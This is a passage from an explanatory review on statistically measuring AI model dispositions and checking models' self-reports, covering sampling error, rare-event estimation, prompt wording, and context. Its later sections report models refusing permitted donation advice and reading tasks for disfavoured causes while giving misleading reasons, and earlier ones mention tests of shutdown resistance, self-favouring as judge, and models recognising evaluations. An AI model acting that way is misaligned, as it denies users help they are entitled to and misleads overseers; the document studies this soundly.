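A better shortcut is to read the model's probabilities directly. If the model must reply with the single letter A or B, the probability it gives to B equals the share of Bs that unlimited sampling at temperature 1 would produce. One query then replaces thousands of samples. In Miller's evenly spread example, this gives the full two-thirds reduction in variance. It does not reduce the error that comes from using only a small set of prompts, such as 20.

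The shortcut of reading the answer letter's probability directly fails when the model reasons before it answers, because that probability depends on the reasoning, which differs from one sample to the next. Reading it after one chain of reasoning gives the rate for that chain alone. The shortcut also fails for open-ended replies, because many sentences can mean the same thing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, computed the probability of one exact sentence containing dangerous chemical instructions, and they point out that the same instructions in a different word order would not be counted. To better estimate how often the model gives the instructions in any wording, they sampled 100 or more replies per prompt and looked for a telltale keyword. This takes far more computation, and the keyword can also appear in a harmless reply. They also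 warn that a multiple-choice answer may not match what the model does in open conversation, even when the letter's probability is exact.

### Behaviors that almost never or almost always occur

If none of the replies shows the behavior, the standard error formula gives zero plus or minus zero, which would mean certainty. The upper limit should instead be the highest true rate that would not make the result surprising. A behavior with a true rate of 1% has a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, of never appearing in 300 independent replies, so the true rate could still be about 1% after 300 replies without the behavior. For n replies, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$. Similarly, if the behavior appears in all 300 replies, the true rate may be as low as 99%. One observed case is enough to refute a self-report of exactly 0%, but confirming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 replies without the behavior.

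For rare behaviors, precision depends on how many cases of the behavior are observed. Ten cases give a margin of error of about 60% of the estimate, and a hundred cases give about 20%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) reports that estimating a probability of about one in 100,000 takes around a million direct samples, nearly all of them uninformative. A test of whether a model gives way under pushback rarely needs that many samples, but they matter for behaviors where a single case could do serious harm.

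Importance sampling cuts the cost by drawing replies from an altered model that shows the behavior often. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains the principle. With $p$ for the original model's probability of a reply, $p^*$ for the altered model's, and $f$ equal to 1 if the reply shows the behavior and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}_{\text{rare}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(x_j)\,\frac{p(x_j)}{p^*(x_j)}$$

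Suppose the original model gives a certain one-word reply with probability 0.001 and the altered model gives it with probability 0.5. Each occurrence in the altered model's samples then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 104 of 200 samples show the reply, the estimate is 104 × 0.002 / 200, or 0.00104. Drawing 200 samples from the original model could not have provided this estimate. Long replies are harder to estimate because each weight is a product of ratios over all tokens, and a few very large weights can dominate the sum. If the altered model never produces some variety of the behavior, the estimate will be too low.

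Researchers check such estimates against direct sampling, which takes much more computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that 1,000 weighted samples mostly agreed with 10,000 direct ones on a set of harmful requests. But 10,000 samples are too few to reliably measure rates below one in several thousand, where the method matters most. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They changed a model's weights to make the event common and tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, for which they had independent reference values. In the settings they could verify best, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. Their models were very small by current standards, with about 120 million and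 2.6 billion parameters.

Splitting methods leave the model unchanged. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling* shifts computation, while replies are still being written, towards those that look likely to end in the event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique from physics, which approaches the event through a series of easier stages. If a tenth of the attempts pass each of five stages, the event has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and no stage needs a huge sample. Wu and Hilton formalized the topic for language models only in 2024, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

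Jones and colleagues address rarity across prompts. A developer may have tested 1,000 prompts and want to know how the worst of 100,000 would behave. They estimate each tested prompt's elicitation probability, the chance $p$ that one reply to it shows the behavior, and convert it to a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. For the ten highest scores they fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it:

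$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and $a$ and $b$ are the fitted slope and intercept. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst of 100,000 prompts. In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the method assumes it shrinks by a quarter again with each further factor of ten. The predicted exponent is then 2.25 for the worst prompt in 10,000, which is a probability of about 0.6%, and 1.69 for the worst in 100,000, which is about 2%.

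To test the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances and split them into small test sets and large sets that stood in for real use. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits the whole distribution. In multiple-choice tests of behavior such as power-seeking, its average error was 5 percentage points. But each forecast relies on a line fitted to only ten points, and the large sets contained the same kind of prompts as the small ones, so the results don't cover users who change their approach. The forecasts are also for the worst prompt, so checking a self-report about the average rate requires a different comparison.

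### Test scenarios written by models

Since new prompts help more than new samples, researchers have begun using models to write them. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) turns a description of a behavior into a test in four stages. A model first works out what the description covers, then writes scenarios that might bring the behavior out. Next, a model plays the user and any software tools in a conversation with the model under test. Finally, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues ran three sets of 100 conversations for each of 16 models on each of four behaviors, including resistance to shutdown and favoring oneself when acting as a judge.

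A set of 100 independent conversations gives a margin of error of about 10 points when the measured rate is near 50%. Bloom can write fresh scenarios for each set, so the spread across the three sets includes some of the variation between scenarios. It can also produce variants of a few scenarios, such as five versions each of ten scenarios, for 50 conversations. If results within a scenario correlate at $\rho = 0.3$, those 50 would give about as much information as 23 independent conversations. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that scenarios with middling scores varied most from run to run, so extra repeats help most there.

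To check Bloom, its developers gave models ten hidden instructions to behave oddly, one at a time, and compared them with the same models without instructions. Bloom separated the two in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the transcripts showed was already about as frequent in the ordinary model. This is good evidence that Bloom detects strong tendencies, but it doesn't establish that a measured rate of 20% is accurate, because nobody knew the true rates. The developers also scored 40 transcripts by hand, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those from Claude Opus 4.1. They had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of that model and of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so agreement may be lower on a new behavior.

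The model that plays the user also affects the result. One instruction made the tested model grow more and more cheerful. The gap between the instructed and ordinary models was about 6 points with most simulators, but 1 point when GPT-5 played the user. The simulated user also keeps going until the behavior appears or the turns run out, so the elicitation rate is how often a persistent questioner succeeds. A fair self-report question would have to describe that questioner.

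*Anthropic's Petri* (2025) describes a tool for exploring many behaviors at once. A researcher writes short instructions for a scenario, an auditor model acts it out with the tested model, and a judge scores the transcript on 36 scales. Anthropic ran 111 instructions on 14 models, with five models serving in turn as auditor and as judge, and obtained 2,775 scores per tested model. All of those scores come from the same 111 scenarios, so they provide much less evidence than 2,775 independent samples would. Rotating the judges also gave slight evidence that some of them favor models from their own developer.

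A few months later, *Anthropic's Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the existing ones more realistic. Recent models often remark that they are being tested, and the changes cut the rate of such remarks by a median of 47% among Claude models. Several models also took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. After reading the transcripts, the developers concluded that some models had probably missed opportunities that were now less obvious. The scenarios had changed but the models were the same. Anthropic calls the absolute scores largely arbitrary because they depend on how many of the scenarios could bring out the behavior at all, and recommends comparing models instead. A self-reported percentage therefore can't be checked against such a score, however many transcripts the score is based on.

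## How much does the measured value depend on the wording of the prompt?

A narrow interval around a measured rate covers only what more replies to the same kind of prompt would give, so rewording the prompt could still move the rate outside it. Some models behave almost identically under dozens of wordings. For others, a change that should make no difference, such as listing option B before option A, shifts the result by more than the gap between two models.

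### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

In psychology, test-retest reliability is how closely results agree when the same people retake a test. Parallel-forms reliability is how closely results agree between two versions of a test meant to measure the same thing. With a language model, a researcher checks the first by repeating a prompt and the second by sending an equivalent prompt.

Suppose a simulated user objects to 1,000 correct answers with "I don't think that's right" and to another 1,000 with "Are you sure about that?". The model gives way 12% of the time after the first objection and 27% of the time after the second. Each rate has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so repeating either test would give nearly the same figure. If the model reports that it gives way to 12% of objections, it is accurate for the first wording and 15 points too low for the second.

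In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' questionnaire answers stay stable across repeated runs and reworded instructions. They gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times each. Each model's answers were consistent enough that a classifier could identify the model behind a new run about 82% of the time, against 11% for guessing. The researchers then reworded the instructions without changing the meaning, the answer options or the output rules. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed little, while other models shifted more, some of them more in one language than in the other. The original prompt ran in April 2026 and the reworded one in June, so updates to the models may explain part of the change. Because questionnaire answers are self-reports, wording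 can affect a model's self-report as well as the behavior it is compared with.

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) traces concern about prompt sensitivity to Sclar and colleagues (2024), who found that formatting alone can change a model's accuracy a great deal and argued that evaluations should report results over many plausible formats. Several groups, including Röttger and colleagues (2024), have warned of the same problem in surveys of models' political views and values.

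### Changes that should make no difference

Researchers check parallel-forms reliability by changing features of the prompt that should not affect the tendency, then measuring it again. They usually paraphrase the prompt, swap the order of the options, change the response format or add irrelevant text.

A set of paraphrases needs to vary widely in wording. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which models chose between two names, cities or numbers, and the prompt could bring out or suppress a preference. Prompts with decisive or judgmental words produced stronger preferences than prompts with aesthetic or psychological ones. A prompt that led models to favor the first of two names also tended to make them favor the first of two cities. Because wording biases choices systematically, ten paraphrases that all use the word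 "choose" could agree because they share the same bias.

Swapping the order of the options shows whether a model favors a position. In *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings, reversing the answer options hardly changed the average score across models. The models' scores under the two orders correlated at 0.93 when they picked from fixed answers but at 0.73 when they answered freely, so their ranking was less stable in the second format. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports small order effects for most models but large ones for gpt-5-mini. That model leaned towards the last-listed option by 23 points when answering yes or no and by 13 points in a forced choice, but towards the first-listed option by 16 points when it restated its view in its own words. Averaging over both orders cancels the lean within each format, but researchers can't use the lean measured in one format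 to correct results in another, because its direction changes.

Option labels can also affect the measured value. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five templates for the same value questions and finds that changing the labels or order of the options affected the scores more than reframing the question did. The models seem to have learned preferences for the labels themselves. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tests 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. Switching the labels from a and b to x and y mostly made little difference, while changing the framing shifted some models' results by more than 20 points and barely affected others.

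A researcher should average over some features of the prompt and report results separately for others. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, suggest deciding which to do for each feature before looking at the data. If the reported result names a feature, as "two-shot accuracy" names the number of solved examples in the prompt, the researcher reports a result for each setting. If the result doesn't name the feature and any version could stand in for any other, the researcher averages over the versions. When in doubt, the researcher reports them separately.

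Averaging over too many kinds of prompt can hide how much a score depends on the prompt. In one test on school science questions, Qwen2-1.5B scored 3.8 points below Llama-3.2-3B when the prompt had no solved examples and 16.6 points above it when the prompt had two. The average over both settings puts Qwen2-1.5B 6.4 points ahead and hides the change in ranking. These scores measure ability, but the same rule applies to dispositions. If a self-report question asks how often the model gives way "to a polite objection", the researcher should average only over different polite objections, because politeness is part of the condition.

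### A risk test in dozens of wordings

In a November 2026 benchmark, Mikaelson and colleagues at Rethink Priorities applied these controls to the choice between a sure payment and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. The model faces each of the eleven sure payments 50 times at temperature 1, so each version of the prompt takes 550 choices and yields one certainty equivalent.

Some versions keep the text and change how the researchers ask for the answer. They vary the response format (multiple choice, free-form or the data format JSON), the order of the options, whether the model sees all eleven payments together or one at a time, and whether it reasons before answering. Another 37 versions, which the researchers call structural, are meant to keep the information and change its expression. They write "5 in 10 times" for 50%, put the options in a table, drop a sentence, or imitate a legal document, a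 sports commentator or a detective novel. The last 31, called semantic, consist of the original prompt and 30 copies with extra text, ranging from "It is a Tuesday" to a claim that most people take the certain amount. (The structural levels in the appendix add up to only 31 versions, including the original.)

Some of these changes give the model relevant information. Two structural versions tell it that its goal is to maximize its tokens, and one semantic version tells it that tokens convert to compute credits. A model that gambles more after reading either sentence could be responding sensibly.

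Mikaelson and colleagues ran the structural and semantic versions on four frontier models. The first row of the table gives the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent across repeats of the same prompt. The other rows give the largest difference between versions, excluding the most variable fifth of the structural and semantic versions. All figures are in tokens, rounded to two decimals.

| What changes | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
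|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt) | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |
| Structural wording | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Semantic additions | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Option order | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payments together or separate | 1.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response format | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5 has the largest spread in every row of the table, which makes it the least stable model, although the accompanying text calls it "substantially more stable than the other models". Showing it the payments together instead of separately moved its certainty equivalent by about 1.5 tokens, or 15% of the gamble's average value. A self-report of 9 tokens from Opus 5 could therefore be right under one presentation and more than a token off under the other.

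The zeros for the other models are partly due to the payments being spaced one token apart. If a change of wording moves the switching point but leaves it between the same two payments, the measured value stays the same.

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in up to three sizes. They tested these models only on changes in format, order, presentation and reasoning. Newer and larger models were generally more stable, with a few exceptions around GPT-5.4 that the researchers can't explain. The models also moved closer to risk neutrality. The certainty equivalent of the full-size model rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which is as close to neutral as one-token steps can show. The smaller models changed less steadily. The nano models fell from 8.97 tokens in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 at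 GPT-5.4, but by GPT-5.6 every size was within half a token of neutral.

The two trends may have one cause. A model that calculates the gamble's average value and picks the larger number will give the same answer however the researcher words the question. The early models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the payments at once or reasoned first, and both conditions make the calculation easier. If this explanation is right, the stability comes from using a fixed rule and is weak evidence of a settled attitude to risk.

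Mikaelson and colleagues also reworded realistic stories in which models avoided risk. In three stories, the bad outcome was a lower quantity, such as less revenue, and rewording shifted the certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24 on its 0-to-1 scale. In the other three, the bad outcome triggered a stated disaster, such as a bridge closing, and the shift was only 0.01 to 0.06. The models avoided risk in both sets, so a measured value can be stable under rewording without being risk-neutral. The researchers suggest that stability depends on whether the prompt leaves the model one obvious rule to follow, but six stories are too few to settle that.

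### Stable wording, changing payoffs

Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish stability across changes in details that shouldn't matter from consistency across larger changes, such as what is at stake and for whom, and a model can have one without the other.

GPT-5.6 Sol barely changed when the prompt was reworded, but it did respond to the size of the stakes. It was risk-neutral when a dollar gamble had an average value of \$10, but gave up about 8% of the gamble's value to avoid risk when the average was \$10 million. Over the same range, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 went from about 5% to 15%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 10% to 24%. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral throughout. The prompt stated the gamble's average value, so poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain the caution.

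One test changed who would receive the tokens. Five of the nine models treated recipients differently, and all five were at least as cautious for a human as for any other recipient. Kimi K3 switched to the sure payment 1.82 tokens earlier for a person than for itself, and Opus 5 switched 1.10 tokens earlier. In another test, the prompt linked the tokens to extra computing power, to stronger steering of the recipient towards helpful behavior, or to money for a person. Of 42 usable comparisons with the plain version of the prompt, 20 showed a reliable change, and 18 of those changes made the model more cautious.

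The last set of checks used thirteen short stories, six about human affairs such as medicine and transit and seven about an AI system's own resources or standing. The researchers first measured how each model handled bare gambles of different sizes and spreads, then compared its choices in each story with that baseline, to separate the effect of the story from the effect of its numbers. Opus 5 was more cautious than its baseline in nine stories, most of all in those about its autonomy, influence, energy and computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro differed from their baselines in only one, about a teachers' pension fund. Context affected older models far more often. Across 21 cells, which also include the token games, it changed GPT-4o's choices in 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13. According to judge models that read the replies, most of the older models worked out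 the average value correctly but let the story outweigh it more often than the newer models did.

The order of the options can determine whether a model makes a choice at all. In the story about autonomy, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to choose 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. A researcher who used only the second order would have missed the problem.

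### How much of the variation belongs to the model

The largest difference between versions is a poor summary, because it tends to grow as the researcher adds versions. Nor does it tell the researcher how many wordings the next study needs. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, answers that question by splitting the variation in a set of measurements into its sources. In the simplest design, every model gets every prompt several times. A reply $r$ from model $m$ to prompt $p$ then has the score

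$$X_{mpr} = \mu + a_m + b_p + c_{mp} + e_{mpr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how far the model is above or below that average, and $b_p$ is the shift the prompt causes in all models. The interaction $c_{mp}$ is the extra effect of that prompt on that model, and $e_{mpr}$ is the random variation in a single reply.

An interaction between model and wording is easy to miss. Suppose model A gives way 10% of the time under one wording and 30% under another, and model B's rates are reversed. Both models and both wordings average 20%, so all the variation lies in the interaction. A researcher who used only one wording would conclude that one model gives way three times as often as the other.

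With $\sigma^2$ for the variance from each source, $n_p$ for the number of prompts and $n_r$ for the number of replies to each, the index of dependability is

$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_p^2}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma_{mp}^2}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma_r^2}{n_p n_r}}$$

Reliability is the share of variation in the measured values that comes from real differences between models. Using more prompts reduces every error term, but collecting more replies to the same prompts reduces only the error from variation among those replies.

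Suppose the variances are 0.01 for models, 0.01 for prompts, 0.03 for the interaction and 0.2 for single replies. These invented figures fit a yes-or-no behavior that occurs about half the time, where models typically differ from the average by 10 points. A researcher who can afford 100 replies per model could spend them in different ways:

| Prompts × replies each | Error variance | Φ |
|---|---|---|
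| 1 × 100 | 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.002 = 0.042 | 0.19 |
| 20 × 5 | 0.0005 + 0.0015 + 0.002 = 0.004 | 0.71 |
| 100 × 1 | 0.0001 + 0.0003 + 0.002 = 0.0024 | 0.81 |

With a single prompt, even unlimited replies would raise the index only to 0.20. The typical error for one model is the square root of the error variance, about 20 points with one prompt and 6 points with 20 prompts. The reasoning is the same as for the design effect in sampling, except that the error now includes prompt effects shared by all models as well as those specific to one.

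The right coefficient depends on the claim being checked. A prompt that makes every model give way more often doesn't change their ranking, so a researcher who only wants to rank models can leave out the term $\sigma_p^2/n_p$. This gives the generalizability coefficient, $E\rho^2$, which in the example is 0.24 for one prompt and 0.74 for 20. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) makes the same distinction between relative and absolute reliability. A self-report that states a percentage is an absolute claim, so Φ is the right coefficient for checking it.

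The formula can also compare things other than models. If a self-report ranks school subjects by how often one model gives way in them, subjects take the place of models. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) examines each model's profile over a set of outcomes. Its coefficient is the share of the variation in that profile that would recur with new test instruments and new replies.

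Researchers estimate the variances by comparing averages at different levels. With $M$ models, $MS_r$ for the average variance among replies to one prompt, $MS_{mp}$ for the variation left in the averages per model and prompt after removing the models' and prompts' own effects, and $MS_m$ for the variation between the models' averages, all in the standard units of analysis of variance,

$$\hat\sigma_{mp}^2 = \frac{MS_{mp}-MS_r}{n_r}, \qquad \hat\sigma_m^2 = \frac{MS_m-MS_{mp}}{n_p n_r}, \qquad \hat\sigma_p^2 = \frac{MS_p-MS_{mp}}{M n_r}$$

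where $MS_p$ is the matching figure for prompts. An estimate can come out negative by chance, and researchers then set it to zero, as in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring. A zero obtained this way means that the design couldn't separate the source from noise, so the source may still matter.

These estimates are rough when there are few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies the method to five models on four safety benchmarks, each run with four scaffolds (the software and instructions around the model). The coefficient was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, which rules out almost nothing. The interaction between models and benchmarks made up 59% of the random variation, so a model that looked safe on one benchmark often didn't on another. Extending the design to eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would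 raise the expected coefficient to only 0.51.

### When the interaction dominates

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports an extreme case of dependence on wording in research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers try to detect this recognition from activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes text. They average the activations on prompts that announce a test, do the same for prompts that look like ordinary use, and subtract one average from the other. The resulting direction is called a probe, and the model's score is how well the probe separates new test prompts from new ordinary ones. Two published studies had compared such scores across model sizes and found opposite trends.

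Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and compared all 36 pairs on identical task text. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, and both published results fell within the range. Four models are few for a correlation, but each pair's trend largely recurred when Noël split the test items into halves, so it wasn't just noise.

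Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the score. To see which extra data would help, Noël used a generalizability coefficient with a second interaction, between models and test items. For $n_p$ prompt pairs and $n_i$ blocks of items, and with $\sigma_e^2$ for the remaining variation, it is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{mp}^2}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_p n_i}}$$

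The interaction between models and prompt pairs, $\sigma_{mp}^2$, was 13.4 times the interaction between models and items, $\sigma_{mi}^2$. With one prompt pair and one block of items, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541. If the models really differed as much as the published scores suggest, reaching the conventional standard of 0.80 would take about nine prompt pairs. With the smaller differences that Noël measured, no number of pairs would be enough.

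The figures depend on the four models in the main design. In repeats with two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, the interaction with prompts again exceeded the interaction with items, but the coefficients across the three families ranged from 0.012 to 0.263. Noël deliberately varied the 36 pairs rather than sampling what researchers tend to write. A probe measures internal activity, so rates of behavior may be less sensitive to wording. Still, the study shows that a large set of test items can produce a precise number that is almost useless for comparing models.

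### Letting the model decline to choose

The problem with forced choice is that a model with no preference must still pick something. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how forcing a choice affects the match between stated and revealed preferences. For stated preferences, the researchers asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which each action favored certain values. Both methods ranked the same 16 values, and the researchers compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation.

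When the models had to choose in both the stated preference test and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two varied widely from model to model. It rose markedly when the models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in the stated test, with those answers left out of the ranking, but still had to choose in the dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many of them.

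The improvement probably comes from removing comparisons in which the model had no clear preference and its forced answer was close to arbitrary. Removing them also narrows the claim, since the models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the stated comparisons. A correlation of 0.7 means that the strong preferences a model volunteers tend to match its forced choices, but it doesn't cover the comparisons the model declined. The correlation collapsed in the last setup because many models answered neutrally in most dilemmas, which left too few choices to rank 16 values reliably. The collapse therefore doesn't show that the models acted against their stated values.

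The format also affected whether more capable models had better-matching preferences. Among the 16 models with a score on a general capability index, they did when only the stated test allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58), but there was no clear relation in the other two setups (−0.2 and −0.04).

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas, to see whether its choices would follow the ranking. The choices then matched the ranking better for a few models but worse for many, including all the Claude models tested. The researchers recommend treating neutral answers as part of the measurement instead of discarding them. For a self-report, this means asking the model both what it would choose and how often it would decline to choose, and comparing both answers with what it does when it is free to decline.

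## Does a tendency measured in a test hold in other situations?

A tendency that stays stable when a prompt is reworded can still shift when the situation changes. GPT-5.6 Sol's attitude to a gamble barely changed across dozens of wordings, but the model became more cautious as the stakes rose. Self-reports usually concern situations outside the test. A developer who asks a model how often it gives way to users mainly wants to know how it will behave in next month's conversations, rather than on the 50 exam questions used to measure the rate.

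### One disposition or a function of context

Suppose a model gives way to 12% of objections when it helps with homework and to 30% when it drafts legal letters. Perhaps the model has a single tendency to give way, somewhere near 20%, and each test measured it badly. Or its tendency depends on the situation, in which case 12% and 30% are both right and 20% describes neither. With $y_c$ for the measured rate in context $c$ and $e_c$ for the measurement error, the two readings are

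$$y_c = d + e_c \qquad \text{or} \qquad y_c = d(c) + e_c$$

where $d$ is one fixed disposition and $d(c)$ takes a different value in each context.

Running both tests again with new prompts helps to show why the results were 12% for homework and 30% for letters. If the second round gives 25% for homework and 18% for letters, the original gap was mostly error. If it gives 13% and 29%, sampling error can't explain the gap, but a fault in one of the tests still could, because it would affect both rounds. For example, the homework test might use lettered options, and the model might lean towards the letter of its first answer. A researcher can check this by measuring the same behavior in the same context with a different format. If the model really is firmer with students, the 12% should predict the new result better than the 30% or the average of the two does. If a faulty test produced the 12%,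 that number will predict nothing outside the test, and repairing the test should bring the two rates together.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes a single direction in the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B that predicts which of two tasks the model will choose. The direction keeps tracking the model's preferences as they shift between prompts and situations. A model can therefore use the same mechanism to choose even when its preferences change. Evidence from inside the network doesn't by itself show that a preference measured in a test will hold in other situations.

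### The same choice inside a different task

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how context affects a model's choices by giving it the same choices in different tasks. The model picked one of two countries, for instance the one with better vibes or the more democratic one, either in answer to a bare question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Five models compared 15 countries on six traits, and every comparison ran 20 times in each order.

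The researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and the model's choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. The rate was also 37% for Llama-3.3-70B alone, and they ran controls on that model. Rewording the prompt produced a significant difference in 10% of comparisons, and changing the temperature did so in 5%, about what chance alone would give.

Relative to its own average, each of the five models also leaned towards countries of the Global South when writing a video script and towards the Global North when answering the bare question. Random error is unlikely to shift all five models the same way, so this is good evidence that the tendency varies with the task. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the preferences themselves change or only the model's guess about what its readers expect, but the distinction doesn't matter for predicting the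 choices.

In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as averting a death in a given region, receiving a sum of money or an AI gaining computing power. Their broad ranking of the outcomes hardly changed with the task, and the rank correlation between contexts averaged 0.96. The rate at which a model traded one outcome against another was much less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was about 2.5 times the lowest, and the amount of money a model treated as equal in value to a human life varied by a factor of 1.9.

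Some of that factor is sampling error, because the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest, and the ratios become erratic when one of the utilities is close to zero. Even so, if a model says it ranks a cure for Alzheimer's above a sum of money, that could be true in all five contexts, but an exchange rate it reports would probably be accurate in only some of them.

In the second experiment, only the Reddit framing shifted ranks more than the bare question did. The bare question was therefore not a neutral average of the other contexts. Many behavioral tests and most self-report questions use bare questions, so a model can accurately describe its behavior in tests but not in an essay or a news article.

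### Dilemmas that a model always resolves the same way

An average over situations can hide how the model behaves in each of them. Taubenfeld and colleagues used realistic dilemmas to test the advice that models give. They started from 161 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, generated 16 dilemmas for each statement, and kept the 2,357 that three annotators unanimously approved. For each dilemma, ten people from a pool of 550 chose between two possible actions. A judge model sorted the tested models' free-form replies into the same two actions. The researchers found no mistakes in a sample of 100, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

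Even on dilemmas where the ten people were evenly split, the tested models mostly gave the same recommendation in more than 90% of their replies. So if a model recommends the assertive action in half of all its replies, that is usually because it recommends it almost always in some dilemmas and almost never in others. A self-report of "about half the time" would match the average but wouldn't predict what the model recommends in any single dilemma. Repeating a dilemma adds little, so a more thorough test needs more dilemmas.

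### From stating a preference to acting on it

Choosing an outcome or recommending an action is still a kind of answer. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether preferences carry over to other kinds of behavior. Five unnamed frontier models first compared 72 potential donation recipients in all 2,556 pairs. In separate queries, each model ranked 36 of the recipients at once. The rankings from the two methods correlated at 0.91 to 0.92, so the measured preferences were consistent. The researchers then observed the models in new conversations.

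| Behavior | How they measured it | Relation to the stated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to support | All 2,556 pairs | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among entities | 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refusing to give donation advice | Number of attempts before the model answered | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
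| Answering reading questions to win a donation for an entity | Accuracy on 9,427 questions | Higher for preferred entities in two models, weakly reversed in one, no relation in two |
| Refusing those reading questions | Attempts needed on 500 questions | More refusals for less-preferred entities in one model, the reverse in one, no clear relation in one; two never refused |
| Completing tasks with software tools to win a donation | Success for the five most and five least preferred entities | No detectable relation |

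The link weakens as the behavior becomes less like the question that measured the preference. Telling a user which of two entities to support is nearly the same choice as saying which one the model prefers. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have led the model to follow its own preference. When the model answers a reading question, the entity's only connection to the task is that it receives the money. In the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred.

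The result for tasks with software tools is hard to interpret because the test was small. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, each model made 400 attempts for preferred entities and 400 for the others. An effect as small as the one on the reading questions would change the outcome of two or three of those attempts, so the test could not have detected it.

Refusals matter more in practice, because a user might get help for one cause and be refused for another without learning why. The reasons models gave for refusing were not reliable either. On the reading questions, models sometimes cited cheating when the pattern of refusals suggested that they disliked the entity.

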